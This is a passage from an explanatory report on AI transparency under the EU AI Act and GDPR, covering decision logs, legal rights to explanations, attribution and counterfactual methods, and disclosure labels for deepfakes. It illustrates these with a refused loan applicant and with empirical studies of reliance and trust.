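
A supplier may also replace the model behind a product name without telling its customers. If the bank logs only the name, its entries for February and March look the same even though different models produced the scores. Under Article 12, logs should help identify a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, and the European draft has a clause on events that may point to one. But the bank cannot log an update it does not know about. It can rent a fixed version and insist on a contract that requires notice of changes. It can also score the same twenty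 test applications every morning, so that a sudden jump in the results reveals an update. These measures do not help if the supplier has withdrawn the old model by November, because the investigator then cannot run it.

Documents change as well. Many systems look up text before they answer, and this one consults the bank's lending policy. If the log holds only a link and someone edits the policy in June, the investigator will read rules that did not exist in March. A simple precaution is to store a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a word. She can use it to check whether a copy is the one the system used, but she cannot recover the text if no copy survives. Storing the full text, as the bank in the example does, is safer, and a lending policy takes up very little storage.

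Chains of AI agents are probably the hardest case for traceability. Suppose one agent reads the applicant's bank statements, a second checks for fraud and a third writes the recommendation. If the first agent misclassifies her rent as a loan repayment and passes on "existing debts: €9,000", the third agent's log will appear correct, because the recommendation is sensible for somebody with that much debt. The investigator has to trace the figure back through every agent, and some of them may belong to other companies that delete their logs after six months. A case number shared by all the agents would make this much easier, provided that each company keeps its records for the same length of time.

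### Checking whether the records work

Buscemi and colleagues turn the Act's requirements into activities that an assessor can carry out. They distinguish controls, which examine procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. For record-keeping, the assessor checks that operational logs exist, that models and data are under version control, that lineage records connect each model to its datasets, and that the company has rules on retention and deletion. The accountability checks include tamper-evident logs, in which any later alteration leaves a trace.

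All of these checks are controls, and a company could pass every one and still fail to reconstruct a particular decision, for instance because its version control covers its own code but not the supplier's model. An assessor could easily add a practical test by picking twenty past decisions at random, asking the company to produce the input, model version, output and responsible person for each, and counting how often it succeeds. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, so it could include this test.

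The mapping is being tested with the Swedish truck maker Scania, on a system that detects cyberattacks on in-vehicle networks. The case is technically demanding, but the people who question the system's output are Scania's engineers, who can see the data and talk to the developers. A refused applicant is in a much weaker position, so the case is limited evidence of how such records would help her.

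Companies typically log inputs, outputs, time stamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these logs miss the cause of many serious failures, which is confusion about who was supposed to decide or check. It proposes recording when authority passed between a person and the system, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone exercised oversight, how people corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares.

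In the loan example, the proposal would fill a real gap. Officer 114's 40 seconds might mean that she read the file quickly, or that the bank had told its officers to confirm every recommendation unless something looked odd. In the second case, the system was effectively making the decision, although the log attributes it to her. Because the example is invented, it cannot show whether companies would fill in such fields honestly.

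Many companies do not yet document their systems well enough for these refinements to matter. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. An assessor may find that nobody recorded how the training data was labelled, and the people who labelled it may have left.

### Whom the logs protect

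One objection to logging is that it collects a great deal of personal data, mainly for the provider's benefit. The bank's log contains the applicant's income and debts, and it times the loan officer's work to the second. The bank decides most of what goes into it. If the applicant sues, the bank can use the log to show that it ran an approved version and that a human confirmed the result, but she has no right under the Act to see the same entries. The European draft defines traceability for Article 12 by what an authority or provider can verify, with no mention of people in her position.

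Part of the reply is that the same records can count against the company. In the example, the investigator discovers the wrong income figure in the log. Without it, the bank could say that the system had considered all relevant information, and the applicant could not prove otherwise. The Dutch families in the childcare benefits scandal were in roughly the same position as that applicant. Deleting logs protects people from leaks, but it also removes evidence they could use in a complaint, so a company that expects to lose may prefer a short retention period.

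A company can partly manage the privacy problem by replacing names with codes, keeping the key separately and deleting entries on a schedule. If it removed the link to the person altogether, the log would be useless for the applicant's complaint. The two draft standards define de-identification, and according to VDE's summary, outsiders may receive logs only if they can store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak but do not give the applicant access.

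The objection is largely right about the Act on that second point. The Act's logging rules are product-safety rules, which help authorities and companies find faulty systems, and an individual benefits from them only if a regulator takes up her case. Two changes would help her without adding any personal data to the log. Companies could base the retention period on the deadline for complaints instead of the six-month minimum, and they could suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives. Both changes would mean keeping some data for longer, but that seems justified because the evidence could otherwise be deleted before the applicant knows she needs it.

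## Explainability and the right to reasons

An investigator needs an explanation as well as a log to find out why two missed payments counted so heavily against the loan applicant. EU law sets three separate requirements for explanations, and a bank can meet one while breaching another.

| Legal basis | Who can make the demand | Who has to meet it | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The deployer, including the staff who oversee the system | The provider | A system whose outputs the deployer can interpret |
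| AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person | The deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The data subject, meaning the person the data is about | The controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to use the data | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

### What each demand covers

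The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" could mean understanding what the output indicates or understanding why the system produced it. A loan officer who knows that one in eight applicants with a score of 580 fails to repay can interpret the score in the first sense, but she still doesn't know why this applicant got 580. The default rate is much easier to supply than the reason. A provider that wanted to provide only the default rate could point out that the instructions for use must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

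Article 14, on human oversight, supports the more demanding reading. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it "in any particular situation". An officer who knows only the average default rate has no basis for treating this applicant differently from anyone else who scored 580. The provider must also enable the officer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation.

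Article 86 gives the applicant a right of her own. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. For the refused loan, an honest answer might be that the system recommended refusal, that an officer confirmed it after 40 seconds, and that the main elements were her income and the two missed payments.

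The GDPR right is older and covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender could once argue that this right did not cover a refusal that a person had signed off. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it also covers decisions by an officer who weighs the system's recommendation against other evidence. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a refused applicant would look to the GDPR first and then to Article 86 for anything the GDPR does not cover.

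How much an Article 86 explanation must contain is unsettled. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that it should let people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to complain to a regulator, which BEUC argues is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse a request for an explanation. The argument about complaints is good, but it stretches the wording of Article 86. In a credit decision, the "main elements of the decision" surely include the applicant's missed payments, but the results of the provider's bias tests are harder to fit into that phrase.

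BEUC asked for official guidelines on this point. In the week the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. It said the guidelines might be adopted by the end of 2026.

### What the Court of Justice decided

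The leading case on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

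An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not meet the company's duty to explain. The company supplied nothing further, and the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the council's decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

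In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The controller also cannot use the system's complexity as a reason to give no explanation. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

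The words "actually applied" rule out searching a refused application for a respectable ground and then offering it as the reason. A lender that does this has given what the ISO/IEC draft calls a justification rather than the rationale. If the Vienna court confirms that the favourable result CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet will have to explain the difference.

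Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. If a controller considers some of the information secret, or if disclosing it would expose other people's data, the controller must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can decide in the company's favour, but it should not refuse the person all information.

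This is a version of the restricted disclosure discussed earlier, with a judge or regulator in place of an auditor. It is a clear improvement on letting the company decide what is secret. However, CK still depends on someone else to compare the explanation with the real calculation, and that person needs the skill to do it. The ruling also leaves much unsettled about how much detail is required. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says that the national court must decide the dispute itself.

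### Models that people can read

A company can meet these demands easily if its model is simple. On a scorecard, for example, every applicant might start with 50 points and need 45 to pass. If one applicant's income adds 10 points and her debts subtract 15, she gets 45 and passes. Anyone can follow the arithmetic and see that a little more debt might have led to a refusal. A short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, is about as easy to follow.

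Gyevnar and colleagues call explanations taken directly from a readable model "ante-hoc" and those inferred after the decision "post-hoc". An ante-hoc explanation is true to the decision process by design. Post-hoc methods work on any model, but they may misrepresent what caused the output. A readable model still needs some translation because, as Gyevnar and colleagues observe, the weights in a linear regression will probably mean nothing to a layperson until somebody puts them into words.

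### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that nobody can interpret. The bank can still feed the network altered applications and see how the score changes. Here the baseline stands for an ordinary applicant.

| Income entered | Debt entered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 50 |
| Applicant's | Baseline | 60 |
| Baseline | Applicant's | 35 |
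| Applicant's | Applicant's | 40 |

Her score is 10 points below the baseline. A feature attribution method divides that difference among the inputs. One of the most widely used, SHAP, relies on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players who each contributed something. The difficulty is that an input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already in place. If the bank enters her income first, the score rises from 50 to 60, and her debt then lowers it to 40, a drop of 20. If it enters her debt first, the score falls from 50 to 35, and her income then raises it by only 5. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

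- income: (10 + 5) / 2 = +7.5
- debt: (−15 − 20) / 2 = −17.5

The two values sum to −10, which is the whole difference. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order in the same way. The result always satisfies

score = baseline + contribution of input 1 + ... + contribution of input *d*,

where *d* is the number of inputs. In practice, the baseline is usually an average over many people's data rather than one ordinary applicant. An exact calculation for 20 inputs involves more than a million combinations, so software normally estimates the values from a sample.

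The applicant could easily take the contribution of −17.5 to mean that paying off her extra debt would gain her 17.5 points, but the table shows that it would gain her 20. She also can't see from the two values that income and debt interact. If their effects simply added up, she would have 50 + 10 − 15 = 45 points and would pass, as she did on the scorecard. The network takes off another 5 points for the combination, which puts her below the pass mark, but the explanation doesn't show this penalty because the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two inputs.

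The numbers also depend on which applicant is used as the baseline. If the baseline applicant has the same debt as she does, the starting score is 35, debt contributes nothing and income contributes +5. Both sets of figures are correct, so a bank that preferred not to discuss how it treats debt could choose the second.

### Changing the inputs until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have had a different result. If the pass mark is 45, the bank can tell the applicant that she would have scored 60 and passed with baseline debt. She can understand this without knowing game theory, and it is close to what the Court suggested for CK. But the explanation is selective, because a smaller reduction in debt or a rise in income might also have been enough, and the bank chooses which to mention.

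People usually want to act on such an explanation, and Günther and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to reapply with $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she will have the money at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, but neither is guaranteed. A complex model might approve her at 32 with $14,000 and refuse her at 34 with the same amount. The bank's explanation would then have been accurate but would not have helped her get the loan.

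Günther and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a counterfactual that isn't "stable" gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. A counterfactual is stable if the model gives the same answer throughout some region around it, or if the same change would work for everyone in some region around the applicant. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether hers is stable, but the bank can find out because it has the model.

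SHAP values can similarly mislead people about how changing an input would change a prediction. In another of their examples, a doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor would conclude that the model would give the younger patient a higher risk if he were older. But Günther and colleagues show a case in which the predicted risk falls with age, even though the SHAP values for age rise. This can happen because a change in age may also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain. The doctor's conclusion is reliable only if the model is additive, meaning that the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others, or nearly additive for patients like this one.

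### Whether the methods agree, and whether they help

Different attribution methods can give different answers for the same decision. A simpler method than SHAP takes the full application and resets one input at a time to the baseline. In the loan example, it assigns −20 to debt and +5 to income, whereas SHAP assigns −17.5 and +7.5. Both methods show that debt counted against the applicant. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on models trained with four real-world datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, including about which inputs mattered most. Data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

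Having several explanations for the same decision complicates a legal right to the reasons "actually applied", because a bank with six to choose from could pick the one that looks best in court. Günther and colleagues add that an adversary can manipulate SHAP and counterfactual explanations, so a regulator should ask which method a company used and whether it tried others first.

Experiments on people who receive explanations are not very encouraging either. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer law school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results. Explanations did not improve the results further, but made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

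The participants had no professional stake in those tasks, so the result might not carry over to experts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, they were right 73% of the time.

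| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Systematically biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. In principle, clinicians could have ignored a biased model when the images showed that it relied on irrelevant areas. But most of the damage from the biased model remained when clinicians saw explanations, and the small improvement over the biased model without them was not statistically significant. Unlike in Bansal and colleagues' study, the explanations did not clearly increase reliance, but they failed when the model was biased, which is when an overseer most needs them.

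In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 participants, mostly using mazes that an AI had offered to solve. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A loan officer, for example, can quickly compare "income €2,400" with a payslip but has no quick way to check a contribution of −17.5.

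Article 14 requires providers to help overseers interpret outputs and stay aware of automation bias, but a persuasive explanation might help with the first while making the second harder. A provider could check for this by giving officers cases in which the system is deliberately wrong and comparing how many errors they catch with and without the explanation, though Article 14 does not require such a test. These studies measured only the decisions of the person using the system. An applicant mainly wants an explanation so that she can contest a refusal, and an explanation that did not improve the officer's accuracy might still show her that the bank had her income wrong.

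### The case for using only readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining opaque models is itself the problem. She points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person who receives it doesn't know whether her case is one of those.

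Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as income, age and payment history. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Three short rules based only on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant could read and dispute those rules, but a typing error in one of the more than one hundred inputs to COMPAS might go unnoticed.

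The usual reply is that accuracy does suffer in many cases. Gyevnar and colleagues write that readable models are usually less accurate and can represent a narrower range of patterns. For X-rays, speech or free text, no known scorecard performs nearly as well as a neural network. Lower accuracy also harms people. If a lender with 100,000 applicants uses a readable model that is one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, it makes 1,000 more mistakes, including refusing some people who would have repaid.

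Making a model readable does not guarantee good oversight. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Across several experiments with 3,800 people, everyone got the same predictions, but the model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Those who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

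The accuracy objection is strong for images and text but fairly weak for ordinary credit scoring, where the inputs are a few dozen named figures. A lender that scores credit with an opaque model should have to show that the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of clear reasons. The experiment with apartment prices weakens the claim that people oversee a model better when they can read it, but it does not affect the applicant's interest. She wants to know the rule the lender applied to her, not to spot errors across many cases, and a lender with a readable model can tell her that rule.

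Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not ban opaque models. But the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment puts some pressure on lenders to use interpretable models, as Rudin recommends, because a lender that picks a model it can't explain is still responsible for explaining it.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards as a remedy for companies that keep their opaque models. A card supplements an ordinary post-hoc explanation with a statement of what the recipient can and cannot conclude from it. The company first analyses how the model behaves around the case being explained, then turns the results into plain sentences. It can automate the writing with text templates.

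Their example for a loan applicant uses German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The company refused her because she has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It then sets out the conditions:

- The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her may alter the result.
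- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and the same advice.

The first condition is strange, since few people would expect a checking account to hurt their chances of getting a loan. Without the card, she might well open one along with her savings account and lose the loan. The card is also useful because it exposes a rule the bank might have trouble defending.

The card for the doctor is more technical. It plots SHAP values for the patient and the 50 most similar patients, with two dotted lines showing how far the prediction can move as one input changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as showing how the prediction changes with that input. The doctor should not read it that way if the lines are far apart, because the plot then does not reflect how the prediction changes. The card cannot fix an uninformative explanation, but it lets the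 doctor recognise one.

The main attraction is that the work moves to the company, which has the model, the data and the staff to analyse them. Günther and colleagues suggest that a provider could supply cards to help meet Article 13, and a deployer could then use them to write the explanations it must give under Article 86. They say this could help with compliance, but no authority has endorsed it.

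The cards have not yet been tested on users, and the studies of reliance are a reason to wait for such tests. A doctor might take a card full of caveats as evidence of a careful company and trust the prediction more. The loan card also describes a simple model, a decision tree that the bank could have shown to the applicant directly. For a network with hundreds of inputs, the list of conditions might run to pages, or the conditions might define a region so small that no real person could stay inside it. A card also describes the model as it is today, and an applicant who saves for two years may come back to a different one. The bank could promise to honour the advice for a fixed period, which would probably help her more than a longer card.

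### Why large language models are harder

Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables in which each column is a separate fact about a person. The classic attribution and counterfactual examples also use data in this form. A language model that ranks CVs or assesses loans instead receives text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A two-page CV might contain 1,000 tokens, and an exact Shapley calculation would need a number of combinations that is 302 digits long. Sampling reduces the calculation but still produces a list of 1,000 small contributions, in which "forklift" can appear as separate scores for "fork" and "lift".

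The bank could group the tokens into phrases or sections, but the result would then depend on how it grouped them. The groups also have no natural baseline to compare them with, because there is no average CV in the way there is an average income. If the software deletes a phrase or replaces it with blanks, the model scores a broken text unlike anything a real applicant would send, and that score may reveal little about how the model scores normal texts.

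Words also interact far more than income and debt do. In "I have never missed a payment", "never" reverses the meaning of the phrase after it and means almost nothing alone. Any method that gives each word a share of the score has to split such effects arbitrarily, as the Shapley rule split the 5-point penalty. A model that handles "never" correctly is therefore far from additive, and the natural reading of SHAP values is safe only when a model is at least nearly additive for similar inputs.

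The output also makes attribution difficult. A credit model returns one number, so it is clear what the contributions should sum to. A language model may write several paragraphs of analysis before it recommends a refusal, and each word depends on the words it has already written. An attribution for the final word "refuse" might point mainly to the model's own previous sentence. Part of the cause may also lie outside the application, in the system prompt or a retrieved policy document, neither of which the applicant saw.

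Counterfactuals carry over to text somewhat better, provided that people choose the changes. If a computer searches for the smallest edit that reverses the decision, it may find that "forklift operator" passes where "forklift driver" fails. That would be good evidence that the tool is arbitrary, but a poor reason to give an applicant. A bank can do better by changing a fact that matters, as in the investigator's income test, and running each version many times. If the system refuses the applicant in 60 of 100 runs with an income of €2,400 and in 10 of 100 with the correct €2,900, it probably refused her loan because of the wrong figure. This gives her a reason she can understand and use, but the method covers only the facts that somebody thought to test.

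A bank could skip this work and ask the model why it refused the applicant, but the fluent answer it got in seconds would be newly generated text. Someone would still have to check whether that text reflects what produced the refusal.

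## Communication to deployers and the public

A refused loan applicant can ask for reasons only if she knows that a system scored her. Telling her is part of communication, the component of transparency in which one party gives another information about an AI system. Explanations concern a single output and usually follow it, whereas most communication comes beforehand and is the same for all recipients. The AI Act sets different duties for different audiences.

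| Audience | Who informs them | What they learn | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Provider | How to use the system, and what it can and cannot do | 13(3) |
| Workers and their representatives | Employer, as deployer | That the employer will use a high-risk system on them | 26(7) |
| People facing a decision | Deployer | That a high-risk system makes the decision or helps to make it | 26(11) |
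| People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | That the system is operating | 50(3) |
| Viewers and readers | Deployer | That AI generated or altered a deepfake or certain published texts | 50(4) |

Of the groups in the table, deployers receive a manual and the rest receive about one sentence of information. Separate rules cover people who chat with an AI system (Article 50(1)) and companies that build on a general-purpose model (Annex XII).

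### Instructions for use

Under Article 13(3), in the text that the European Commission publishes, the instructions for a high-risk system must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, with the metrics used and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them
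- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- where applicable, features that help explain the output, and information for interpreting it
- when appropriate, performance for specific people or groups
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training, validation and test data
- changes to the system that the provider has already planned
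- the human oversight measures
- the computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The words "when appropriate" give providers some discretion over whether to report performance for particular groups. This information seems appropriate for almost any recruitment tool. A supermarket using the tool can't watch for lower scores among older applicants if nobody has told it that the tool tends to produce them.

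The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the first two requirements conflict. Recital 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) offers some help by recommending examples of the system's limitations and of uses the provider rules out. It also asks providers to consider what their deployers are likely to know. Recruiters at a supermarket, for example, probably know a lot about CVs but very little about validation data.

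Suppose the recruitment tool has trouble with two-column CVs and the supermarket rejects everyone who scores below 50. A poor sentence about this limitation would be:

> Results may vary, and users should always apply professional judgement.

A good one would be:

> In our tests, the tool scored two-column CVs up to 14 points lower than the same text in one column, so read any two-column CV that scores 36 to 49 before rejecting it.

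The poor sentence is true of almost any software, and a recruiter would do nothing differently after reading it. After reading the good one, she knows which CVs to open, even if she has no idea why the tool makes the mistake. The good sentence is harder to write because the provider has to run the test and admit the fault to its customers. A competitor that never tested two-column CVs might prefer the poor one, but Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, and an unusual CV layout is surely foreseeable.

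### Notices to workers and affected persons

Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For example, a supermarket that wants to use such a system to evaluate its cashiers must tell them first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* page describes this as a way to ensure workers are informed even where other laws on informing and consulting them do not apply. Article 26(7) itself does not give the cashiers a say in the decision.

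Article 26(11) covers job applicants, even when the system only assists a human decision. The supermarket must inform them that they are "subject to the use" of the system, but the paragraph does not set a time or form for doing so, so an employer might argue that a line in the rejection letter is enough. Article 50(5) requires clear and timely notice, but only for the information required by Article 50 itself. The Act therefore gives a viewer of a fake advert a firmer claim to a prominent notice than it gives an applicant whose job depends on the software, though data protection law may fill some of the gap.

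### Notices to the public

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* page reproduces Article 50 in full. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret it with examples. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Article 50(3) covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, and systems that use such data to sort people into categories, such as age groups. A museum that estimates visitors' ages by camera could inform them with a notice at every entrance to the room. Article 50(3) does not require the museum to explain why it estimates ages, although data protection law may. An unlawful system remains unlawful even if the museum posts a notice.

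Under Article 50(4), deployers must label deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Evidently artistic or satirical works still need a disclosure, but only one that does not spoil the work. People who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, so the duty does not cover much of what circulates on social media.

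The rule for text is narrower, applying only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as an AI-generated newspaper summary of a town council's decision. The newspaper can omit the label if someone has reviewed the substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least include fact-checking, so checking only the grammar would not count.

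Article 50(5) requires all these notices to be clear and distinguishable, to meet accessibility rules, and to reach each person no later than their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission considers that information people can easily miss does not meet these requirements, for example if it appears only in a manual, in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. A label at the start of a video may not be enough either if people are likely to join halfway through.

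### Marks that software reads first

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, for instance with metadata or an invisible watermark. People need a detection tool to find the mark and give them a readable result, so deployers can't rely on the mark in place of a visible deepfake label.

Marks help the public only if they survive distribution and somebody acts on them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded marked content from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads and commonly removed the marks afterwards. They also had experts examine 500 posts on topics such as elections and public health. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified carried a platform label, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

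### Whether people notice and understand the notices

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the gaze of 40 people recruited on a research campus as they read news articles. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. One group then read eight with a one-line notice about the use of AI, and the other read eight with a detailed notice that described what the AI did and how human editors checked it. The researchers told participants to read the notice before each article, but six of the 40 later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. People reading at home without that instruction would presumably miss more notices.

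Among those who did read the notices, total fixation time, a measure of attention based on how long the eyes rested on points of the page, was 19% higher with one-line notices than with detailed ones. Detailed notices didn't raise it above the level for articles with no notice. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice makes readers wonder what the AI did and search the article for clues. One of their short notices stated that an AI tool "was used to add an extra layer to the editing process", which would puzzle most people.

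The result supports long notices less than it appears to. The researchers measured gaze over the whole page, so they can't tell whether people read the long notice carefully or skimmed it. They had usable eye-tracking data from only 30 people and did not test what anyone had understood. Six participants thought that readers would skip detailed notices, as they do cookie banners. A one-hour experiment could not test for this kind of habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something after seeing it many times. This is a serious gap in the evidence because people will encounter these labels every day.

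In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels changed how participants explored a face, especially when AI had generated it, but did not reliably change how quickly they first looked at it.

People who notice a label may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people about claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images made participants less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true, although it only described where the image came from. If viewers take a missing label as a sign of authenticity, unlabelled deepfakes may become more convincing as labels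 spread. Platforms failed to label two-thirds of the deepfakes in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfake videos continued to influence people who had been explicitly warned that the videos were fake. In the three preregistered experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 175, 275 and 223 participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, in some conditions after a warning. Labelling such a video therefore protects the person shown in it much less well than removing it would.

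### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person or firm that makes it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss of trust.

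In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust after disclosure to reduced legitimacy, because people see the use of AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. In their experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell most when a third party exposed the use of AI.

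The size of the penalty probably depends on the audience's norms. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher on trust and quality when they knew a language model had been involved. Many regarded disclosure as good professional practice. Most job applicants and newspaper readers are not machine-learning experts, so the 13 experiments are a better guide to what a supermarket or newspaper should expect.

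People may also doubt the disclosure itself. In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants accepted a cost to themselves to punish others for using language models. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. An employer that tells applicants "we use AI only a little" might face the same suspicion, so it has a practical reason to keep logs that an outsider can check.

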